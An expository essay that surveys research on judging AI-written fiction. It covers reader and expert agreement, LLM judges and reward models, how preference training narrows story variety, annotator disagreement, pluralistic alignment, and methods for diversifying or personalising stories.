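A study of visual work supports a similar distinction between shared standards and personal taste. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026), 28 creative professionals compared AI-generated advertisements, brand images, web pages, desktop applications and product videos, and rated each output on how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how visually appealing it was. They agreed more with each other about whether an output followed the prompt than about its appeal. The paper gives no separate agreement figure for each quality, so we don't know how large this difference was.

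In one example, reviewers gave an advertising image between one and four out of five for visual appeal. One thought it looked like luxury fashion photography, and another thought it looked cheap. But most reviewers made similar complaints about illegible text and a confused layout.

Agreement also depended on the stage of the work. Hopkins and colleagues used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, to measure how similarly the professionals ranked the outputs.

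| Stage | Advertising images | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| First ideas | 0.345 | 0.484 |
| Developed design | 0.436 | 0.293 |
| Final corrections | 0.549 | 0.333 |

For advertisements, reviewers increasingly looked at things they could check, such as typography. Comments about it rose from 3% at the first stage to about 34% at the last. By the last stage, every model was producing working web pages, and reviewers gave more personal reasons for their choices among them.

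Stories may work in a similar way. Guan and colleagues' workers agreed well when their main task was to penalise broken plots, and the seven students disagreed about stories that had few such faults. But agreement depends less clearly on the type of criterion for stories. HANNA's workers agreed about as much on relevance to the prompt as on engagement. A story can relate subtly to its prompt, so judging relevance may take more interpretation than checking whether an image contains the right product.

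### What an average preference leaves out

A much larger study appeared in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University studied how readers respond to AI fiction. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told each reader, sometimes falsely, that a human or an AI had written the story. Readers then rated how absorbing and how good it was.

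On average, readers rated the AI's stories higher for both. They also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a human had written, whoever the real author was. They were poor at telling AI-written stories from human-written ones for themselves, according to Mehrotra (2026) in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*.

With about 280 readers per story, the averages should be fairly precise for these six stories. But each side had only three stories, so a single weak human story could have changed the result. That risk would remain even with another thousand readers, so the study would need more stories, such as another thirty, to reduce it.

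The higher average also doesn't show that most people prefer AI stories. Suppose every reader would give an AI story four out of five, while 60% would give a human story five and 40% would give it two. The human story's average would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8, so the AI story would have the higher average even though most readers prefer the human one. Because each person in the Villanova study read only one story, the ratings can't show how many people would have preferred each kind.

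A rating may also reflect who readers think wrote the story. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes experiments in which people enjoyed identical text less, and found it less authentic, when they believed that AI had been involved. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human, and presenting the work as a collaboration, but none of these reliably reduced the effect. The business students in the first table also gave AI-written synopses lower ratings when told that an AI had written them. But they rated human-written synopses higher when the label falsely said "AI", so the effect may vary.

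For some purposes, this is a bias. An editor who wants to know whether a paragraph is well written should get the same answer whoever wrote it. But some readers value a memoir of grief partly because someone lived through it, and they would have a reason to value it less if nobody had. Researchers should hide the author if they want ratings of the text alone, and state the author truthfully if they want ratings of the text as that author's work.

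Hiding the author may not be enough to prevent bias in expert readers. Marco and colleagues note that the critics who read synopses by Pron and GPT-4 became better at recognising the AI's as they went on. Some of their preference for Pron could therefore reflect their opinion of AI writing in general, but it could equally reflect weaknesses they noticed repeatedly in GPT-4's synopses.

### Automatic measures of creativity

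Expert readers are expensive, so researchers have looked for measures a computer can calculate from the text. One idea is that original writing should be hard to predict. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and a text full of improbable words counts as more original.

Marco and colleagues use a simple version:

predictability = Σ log p(word | preceding words)

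Every term is negative or zero, so the sum usually falls as the text gets longer. A long story can score as more original than a short one even if its words are just as predictable. Dividing the sum by the number of words, as a related measure called perplexity does, avoids this.

In the psychological-depth study, perplexity was a poor guide to readers' preferences. The reasoning model's story had the higher perplexity in all 60 pairs, so a program that always preferred the less predictable story would have chosen it every time. Readers gave the reasoning model 55.2% of their votes overall and favored the other story in the DeepSeek pairs. Two measures of varied vocabulary did no better, since neither had a statistically clear relationship with readers' preferences.

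Of the features the researchers tested, sentence length had the strongest relationship with readers' votes. Readers tended to prefer the reasoning model when its sentences were shorter than its rival's, with a correlation of −0.59 between the difference in length and the share of votes. GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's, so some of its small lead may come from style rather than depth. But critics preferred Pron to GPT-4 even though Pron's sentences were longer, so we can't conclude that short sentences make a story better.

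### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that rates or compares texts in place of human readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues tried three in 2023, and their answers to the 14 tests barely correlated with the experts'. Judges have improved since then, but the newer studies show that a judge can agree with one group of readers but not another.

The psychological-depth study built its judge from several language models. The researchers gave the models examples of human ratings, chose the best model for each of the five qualities, and had it rate every story on that quality from one to five. On the older collection of stories, the judge's ratings correlated at 0.644 with the average human rating. The researchers say this figure is probably optimistic because they chose the models using the same stories.

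On the new pairs, the judge preferred the reasoning model's story 59 times out of 60 (98.3%), while readers gave it 55.2% of their votes. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because if one model's stories were always slightly better, a very precise judge would choose them every time, while readers with varied tastes would still split their votes. The DeepSeek pairs are better evidence of a fault in the judge, because it chose R1 in 95% of them while readers leaned towards V3. It also chose R1's story in the pair where all seven readers preferred V3's.

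The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, especially for engagement, where the correlation between sentence length and score was −0.70. That could explain some of its preference for GPT-5, but the two DeepSeek models write sentences of almost the same length. The researchers tested only one way of building a judge, and a model that compared two stories directly might behave differently.

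*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger group of readers, the users of a Reddit forum where people write stories to shared prompts and others vote for the ones they like. The researchers collected pairs of stories written to the same prompt in which one had clearly more votes. They kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later, so that it hadn't had more time to gather votes. About 65% of the winners were longer than the losers, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

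In one pair, the prompt asked for a story of at most 50 words with a twist. The winner describes a singer who bows to thunderous applause and then starts to wash her hair. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs themselves and found that the winners often had a surprise or a clever joke.

On 2,480 test pairs, the best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the winner 73% of the time, though newer models have since replaced it and may do better. The researchers also trained reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score a text, on 43,827 earlier pairs. These reached 78%.

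The best of the trained models did much worse with other readers. It agreed with the experts in the *New Yorker* study on 68 of 144 comparisons, or 47%, no better than guessing. The researchers also had it pick the best and worst of many AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts. Crowd workers shown both stories preferred the one it rated best 56.4% of the time, which is better than chance but far below 78%. The new stories differed from the training stories in length or authorship, so we can't attribute the whole drop to different tastes. Either way, a score from this model mainly predicts what users of one forum would vote for.

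A language model used as a judge may also apply different standards from people. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, studied judgements of ideas for business and environmental problems. They asked six language models how important each of 26 standards was. Earlier research had found that people use all 26, but on average the models rated only 17 as important. They gave most weight to novelty and little to context, such as whether a product has a well-known brand.

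The models differed from one another. GPT-4.1 mini treated 20 standards as important, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 11. When the models rated 1,103 ideas, GPT-4.1 mini's ratings correlated at 0.52 with the average of three trained human raters, and Gemini's at 0.41. The average of all six models correlated at 0.50, so combining them did not remove the difference from people. In another experiment, information about a product's market and reputation changed people's creativity ratings but hardly affected the models'.

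This last result may matter for fiction, because human readers respond to information about the author. A judge that ignores this information could be useful for rating the text alone, but it would poorly predict how readers will receive a book that names its author. Lyu and colleagues did not test stories, so this remains to be checked.

### What a quality score should state

To check the claim that GPT-5 writes better stories than GPT-4o, we need to know who compared them and what they were asked. In the psychological-depth study, seven English and psychology students at one university read 20 pairs of short stories and chose GPT-5's story for empathy 69% of the time, with a 95% interval from 56% to 84%. This result is more exact because it specifies the readers, the criterion and the comparison, and the interval allows for the small sample. The same readers' overall preferences did not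 clearly favor either model.

Which readers should judge a story depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A literary magazine might reasonably ask experienced editors, and a company that sells light fiction might ask its customers. If the editors are also the intended audience, their preferences matter for that reason alone. Someone who uses those preferences to claim what everyone ought to admire also needs an argument, such as Hume's, that the editors are better judges, and should show that the editors agree with each other.

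The criterion should be narrow enough for readers to know what they are judging. "Which story made you care more about the main character?" and "Which story has fewer contradictions?" are clearer than "Which is better?" Researchers who want an overall preference should also ask about the separate qualities, because two readers may give the same verdict for opposite reasons.

The comparison should include the names of the human writers or the source of their stories, the AI's version and instructions, and whether readers knew who wrote what. A model that beats twelve weak generators may still lose to an average amateur. Researchers should also report how many readers preferred each side, since an average can hide a minority with strong feelings.

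A score from an LLM judge needs the same information about the people whose ratings researchers used to train or check it. For instance, the *LitBench* model's score could carry the label "predicted votes from readers of a Reddit story forum". An editor could then see that the score might not predict what the *New Yorker* would publish.

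## Collecting and generating many acceptable stories

Developers use reward models both to rank finished stories and to train the models that write stories, so the preferences behind the score influence every story the trained model produces. When readers want different things, training on one score can turn a modest majority preference into nearly uniform output.

### How one score narrows what a model writes

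Researchers often fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula. It makes the chance that a reader prefers story A to story B depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a prompt has only two possible stories, one in plain prose and one in ornate prose, and 60% of readers prefer the plain one. The gap between the stories' scores that reproduces this split is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if every reader were nearly indifferent and chose the plain story six times in ten, so the scores don't show whether readers' tastes are divided.

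Developers then train a writing model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. If training reaches its optimum,

new share of a story ∝ original share × e^(score/β)

A model that began with equal shares of plain and ornate stories therefore ends with odds of 1.5^(1/β) in favour of plain ones.

| β | Odds of plain to ornate | Share of plain stories |
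|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

With β at 1, the model's output happens to match the readers' split. With β at 0.1, ornate stories make up 2% of the output, even though four in ten readers prefer them and nobody has said that ornate prose is bad.

Taking a majority vote on each pair before training makes this worse. The plain story wins 68% of these majority votes with five readers per pair, and 85% with 25. A reward model trained on the winners learns a larger gap between the plain story and the other one, so even with β at 1 the writing model would produce 68% or 85% plain stories. Adding more readers per pair would therefore reduce variety.

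Narrowing can be the better choice when each reader gets one story and the system has no information about them. Writing only plain stories then pleases 60% of readers, while a 60–40 mixture pleases 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Variety helps when readers can choose. If everyone gets two stories from the model that writes 98% plain prose, only about 61% will find a story in the style they prefer, compared with all readers if everyone gets one story in each style.

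Measured gaps between models can be small. In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 marketing professionals made 11,012 comparisons between language models' ideas for brands. By their Bradley–Terry scores, the best of 16 models would beat the worst only about 61% of the time. The American professionals favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower among their British and Australian counterparts.

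*Narrative Flattening* (2026) also finds evidence of narrowing in fiction. It follows one family of models through four training stages and concludes that the later stages reduce variation in theme, emotion and style. One of those stages is supervised training on example answers, so reward scores may not be the only cause.

### How much disagreement in preference data is error

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* against treating all annotator disagreement as error, so the 40% who chose ornate prose may not have been careless. They think datasets should preserve human label variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German) because it reflects differences in people's values, whether or not it makes a model more accurate. They report that over 30% of examples in two public preference datasets contain disagreement, and that less than a quarter of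 those cases are pure annotation error. They add that major public datasets usually have one annotator per comparison or a single merged label.

The figures come from *Diverging Preferences* (2024), for which Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained each annotator's labels from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Both datasets contain chatbot requests, each with two candidate answers. Four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, and three to five people scored each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers examined samples of the disputed pairs and recorded likely causes of the disagreement, often more than one per pair.

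| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One dispute over taste concerned a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". Both answers gave suitable nonsense verse, so it doesn't seem wrong to prefer either one.

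The last row of the table, though, covers mistakes in the chatbots' answers, not careless annotation. Some annotators may have missed these mistakes or thought them unimportant. Even if someone had clicked at random, the researchers could have found a plausible reason for the dispute, because most pairs of answers differ in length or format. Their analysis shows that a sensible reason for disagreeing usually existed, but not that annotators acted on it. Asking annotators to review their own reasons, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, would be a better test.

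Zhang and colleagues also checked whether ordinary reward models give two answers closer scores when people disagree about which is better. If they did, a small gap would help identify disputed pairs. Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 at identifying these pairs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model that predicted both an average and a spread for each answer scored 0.62 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other, and it predicted preferences just as accurately. The improvement is modest, but it could help developers find pairs they shouldn't treat as settled.

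*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) calls a single ground truth meaningless in creative writing, but still trains its story reward model on one preferred story per pair. Professional screenwriters labelled over 4,000 pairs. The paper adds machine-labelled pairs only when several language models all chose the same story, regardless of the order in which the two were shown. This filter excludes the pairs on which reasonable judges are most likely to differ. The reward model matched human judgments 68% of the time, but with one label per pair, we can't tell how much of the other 32% is error and how much is a difference in taste.

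### Collecting more stories and more readers

A dataset can show that a prompt has many good answers by including several. WritingPrompts contains different stories that Reddit users posted under the same prompt. With ten human responses to a prompt, a researcher can check whether ten machine stories vary as much. For training, *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026) reports that models generalise better when they learn from multiple responses to each prompt.

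Researchers can also collect many ratings of each output. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) built Infinity-Chat from real conversations with chatbots. They used GPT-4o to filter 37,426 short English requests down to 26,070 open-ended ones, which have more than one valid answer. About 58% of these open-ended requests were for creative content.

They collected ratings for only 50 of the requests. For each request, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from one to five, making 18,750 ratings. They also had 25 people compare each of ten pairs of answers per request, making 12,500 judgments. If 60% of all readers prefer one answer, an estimate from 25 randomly chosen readers has a standard error of about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a near-even split from near agreement, but not 60% from 65%.

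Jiang and colleagues found that reward models and LLM judges tracked the average human rating less well when answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because answers with nearly equal averages leave little difference for a judge to detect. The comparison used only averages, so it didn't test whether a judge could predict how readers' ratings would differ.

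Adding more readers won't reveal different tastes if the candidate stories are too similar. For example, no reader can show a preference for ornate prose if every story is in plain prose. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with values in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among four answers to everyday requests, then had 21 language models answer the same requests in English. The models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

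The researchers got more varied candidates by asking one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", instead of sampling four answers separately. The share of sets with at least one answer expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one emphasising economic and physical security rose from 30% to 53%. Fine-tuning on ordinary candidates barely moved models towards a chosen set of values, but models trained on the varied candidates beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers for training and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models could learn each value as GPT-4o judges it.

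They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, which should help researchers tell a lasting preference from a mistake. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset on values, has about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil.

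Neither dataset is mainly about fiction, but the same method would suit it. Researchers could ask for four stories that differ in style or outcome, then have readers in several countries choose among them and say why.

### When two stories count as different

*Artificial Hivemind* presents evidence that language models repeat themselves and one another. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 100 requests from each model. They computed an embedding (a list of numbers) for each answer and measured the cosine similarity between embeddings, where 1 means that two point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and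 the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, doubt that the similarity figures show this. Two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, which raises their similarity even when their ideas differ. Pairs of answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often, so they still showed some repetition beyond this baseline.

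They also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. Of 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver, and there were many rarer images. Of the answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% weaving. These results contradict the description of two main groups, but they hardly show that the models were varied.

People may also use the river, an ancient metaphor. Researchers need human answers to the same request to know whether models' answers are less varied than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect some, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

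Stories are even harder to count. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* gives several model-written stories about a baker who hides encouraging messages in fortune cookies, and describes their protagonists, settings and emotional registers as entirely different. In one, Mei works alone before dawn and writes, "You are doing better than you think." In another, Anh starts writing messages after her daughter leaves for college and the house grows too quiet. A program that compared names and settings would count these as two stories, but a reader who cared about plot might count them as one, since in both a solitary woman comforts strangers with handwritten notes.

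Both counts are correct, so anyone who calls a set of stories varied has to say how the stories differ. An editor choosing stories for an anthology may want different plots, while a teacher showing students how point of view works may want the same plot told from several points of view.

### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism, which give a writing model different ways to respond to differences among readers. Suppose the prompt is for a story about a man who finds his neighbour's missing dog the day after the neighbour bought a new one.

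A model has Overton pluralism if it presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. For this prompt, the model might offer one story in which the man returns the dog, one in which he keeps it, and one in which the neighbour refuses to take it back.

Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully follows a perspective or attribute that someone specifies. The user might ask for the story from the new dog's point of view, or as a moral tale for children. A model would fail if it wrote the same story for each request and changed only the narrator's name.

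A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 70% of the writers in a workshop have the man return the dog, the model should do so in about 70% of its stories. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the goal as

P_model(y | x, g) ≈ P_human(y | x, g)

where x is the prompt, y is an answer and g is the group in question.

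A model can meet one of these goals and miss another. The model that writes plain prose 98% of the time is far from the readers' 60–40 split, but it could still be steerable if it writes good ornate prose on request. That would help readers who know what to ask for. Researchers therefore need a list of defensible answers to assess Overton pluralism, checks of faithfulness to assess steerability, and human frequencies to assess distributional pluralism.

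These definitions fit stories imperfectly. A prompt usually allows far more reasonable stories than a model can present, so an Overton set can cover only some chosen differences, such as what happens to the dog. Sorensen and colleagues also allow one response to combine several answers, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small model to do this. Combining answers works for advice, but a story in which the man both returns the dog and keeps it would usually make no sense. For distributional pluralism, someone must choose which group's frequencies the model should copy, and the endings people write may not be the ones they like to read.

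### Training and prompting for variety

Variety is a property of a group of stories, so a score for one story can't reward it. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) therefore trained a model on comparisons between groups of responses, aiming for fiction that was both better and more varied in genre. It reports that this method produced higher writing quality than training on single responses.

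In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) introduce DivLM, a method that rewards differences in genre, style, tone and names. They note that earlier methods, including one that Chung and colleagues developed for creative writing in 2025, mostly reward different wording or distance between embeddings.

After training on novels and other long fiction, two small open models each wrote a group of stories for every prompt. A language model then classified each story into one of nine genres, three styles and three tones. A story received a higher reward when its group was spread evenly over these categories, and also when its names were rare in the group. In the simplest version, the reward for names is 1 minus the average share of the other stories that use each name. If a story's characters are Lily and Tom, and every other story has a Lily but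 none has a Tom, the reward is 1 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

The total reward has a quality threshold:

reward = quality, if quality is below the threshold
reward = quality + diversity, otherwise

Without the threshold, a model could earn points for strange but broken stories. DivLM raised diversity scores by more than 9% on average compared with other methods, reportedly without lowering overall quality.

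A varied set of stories isn't necessarily a good one, and the threshold only partly deals with this. Apart from penalties for badly flawed text, it checks whether a story follows the prompt, reaches an end and avoids comments about itself. A dull story could pass all three checks. The researchers also chose the even spread over genres, which may not suit every prompt. For a prompt about a haunted hospital, four horror stories that frighten people in different ways may be better than one horror story, one romance and two comedies.

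Prompting takes fewer resources than training. In verbalized sampling, the user asks a model for several answers and the probability of each. The model has to go beyond its most typical answer to fill the list, and the user can pick a less likely one. The stated probabilities may not match how often people would write those answers, so they don't make the model distributionally pluralistic.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five ways of asking for less predictable metaphors, with 15 models and 12 topics. All five increased the spread of the metaphors' embeddings. One prompt told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to avoid whatever most language models would write. With these two prompts, the most common idea's share of the answers that the labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3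 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the study did not settle whether quality suffered.

### Scoring a set of stories

Suppose a model writes four stories for one prompt: a plain one, an ornate one, a comic one and a compromise that is mildly funny and moderately ornate. Anna likes plain prose, Ben likes ornate prose and Clara likes comedy. They each rate all four stories from one to five.

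| Story | Anna | Ben | Clara | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Ornate | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Comic | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.67 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |

The compromise has by far the best average, but it is nobody's favourite. A developer who trained a model on these averages would get more stories like it. To see what the other three are worth together, we can score a set by how well each reader's favourite serves that reader:

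score of a set = average over readers of (that reader's highest rating in the set)

The compromise alone scores 4, and so would ten close copies of it. The plain, ornate and comic stories together score 5. If there is room for only two stories, the best choice is the compromise and any one of the others, which together score 4.33. The plain and ornate stories together score 4, because Clara rates neither above 2.

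A score of 4 can therefore mean that everyone is fairly happy or that two readers are delighted and one is badly served. Xu and colleagues suggest reporting minority regret, which is how much a minority loses compared with a system built for it. Clara loses three points with the plain and ornate pair, while each reader loses one with the compromise.

The set also needs a minimum standard of quality. It is better to remove stories for faults that readers of any taste would recognise, such as an unintended contradiction or a missing ending, than for a low average rating. Removing every story with an average below three would leave only the compromise story.

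Counting distinct stories helps when there aren't enough readers to rate everything. A simple count can mislead if nearly all the stories are alike, so Schaeffer and colleagues use the effective number, e^(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), where pₖ is the share of stories of kind k. If the man returns the dog in eight of ten stories and keeps it in two, the effective number of outcomes is 1.65. With five of each, it is 2. Bhat and colleagues instead average the embedding distances between all pairs of ten answers. This method needs no categories, but ten answers that mostly share one idea, with a few exceptions, can have the same average as ten mild variations on a theme.

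Adding a story can never lower the favourite-based score, so comparisons are fair only between sets of the same size. The score is also realistic only if readers find their favourites. If Anna, Ben and Clara each picked one of the three specialised stories at random, their average rating would be 2.67, well below the 4 they would all give the compromise. Readers of a varied set therefore need help choosing, such as a short description of each story, or a system that chooses for them.

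### Writing for one reader

*PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025) presents a method for tailoring a story to a particular reader without retraining a model. The system starts with an ordinary draft and a small sample of the reader's past judgments. One language model describes the reader's tastes from this sample. Another plays the reader, writes three to five criteria the reader would probably use, and criticises the draft by them. A third model then revises the draft, and the criticism and revision repeat up to seven times.

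On a collection of longer plots, an automatic judge chose *PREFINE*'s version 67% of the time over one from a model that simply had the reader's history in its prompt, and 83% of the time over one from a method that revised stories by fixed criteria of general quality. The history was a single earlier choice between two plots, so the system had little information about these readers. The percentages also exclude about half the comparisons, because the judge changed its choice in those when the two plots swapped places.

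The study of real readers was small but more convincing. Fourteen graduate students each supplied ratings and comments on stories, then read four sets of three new ones. On average, they rated *PREFINE*'s stories 7.8 out of 10 for matching their preferences. When they ranked the three stories in each set, *PREFINE* had an average rank of 1.35, compared with 1.98 for revision by fixed criteria and 2.67 for including the history in the prompt.

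Readers might have preferred these stories because they were better in general, not because they were personal. GPT-4o gave similar ratings for general quality to *PREFINE*'s stories and those revised by fixed criteria, which counts against this explanation. A more direct test would be to give Anna's story to Ben and Ben's to Anna. If each liked the other's story as much as their own, the system would have improved the writing without personalising it.

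Even successful personalisation could narrow what each person reads. In *PREFINE*'s second collection, the history was four film reviews. Someone who happened to review four thrillers might get criteria that reward suspense and then have little chance to show a taste for comedy. If a service kept adding the resulting ratings to the history, its estimate of the reader's tastes could become more certain without becoming more accurate. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by broad attributes can reduce people to stereotypes.

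This could happen even as stories became more varied overall. A thousand readers might get a thousand different kinds of story, with each reader seeing only one kind. Measures of a model's overall diversity would not reveal the problem, so researchers would need to measure variety separately for each reader.

Ueda and Takayanagi tested how well stories fitted existing preferences, so their results don't show whether tastes narrow over time. Narrowing would matter if Hume was right that good judgment requires practice and comparison between many works. Readers also change their minds, as Anna might if Ben persuaded her to try an ornate story. A service could test whether close matches narrow tastes by sending some randomly chosen readers one story in five from outside their profile, then checking after several months whether they enjoyed a wider range of stories than readers who received only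 close matches.
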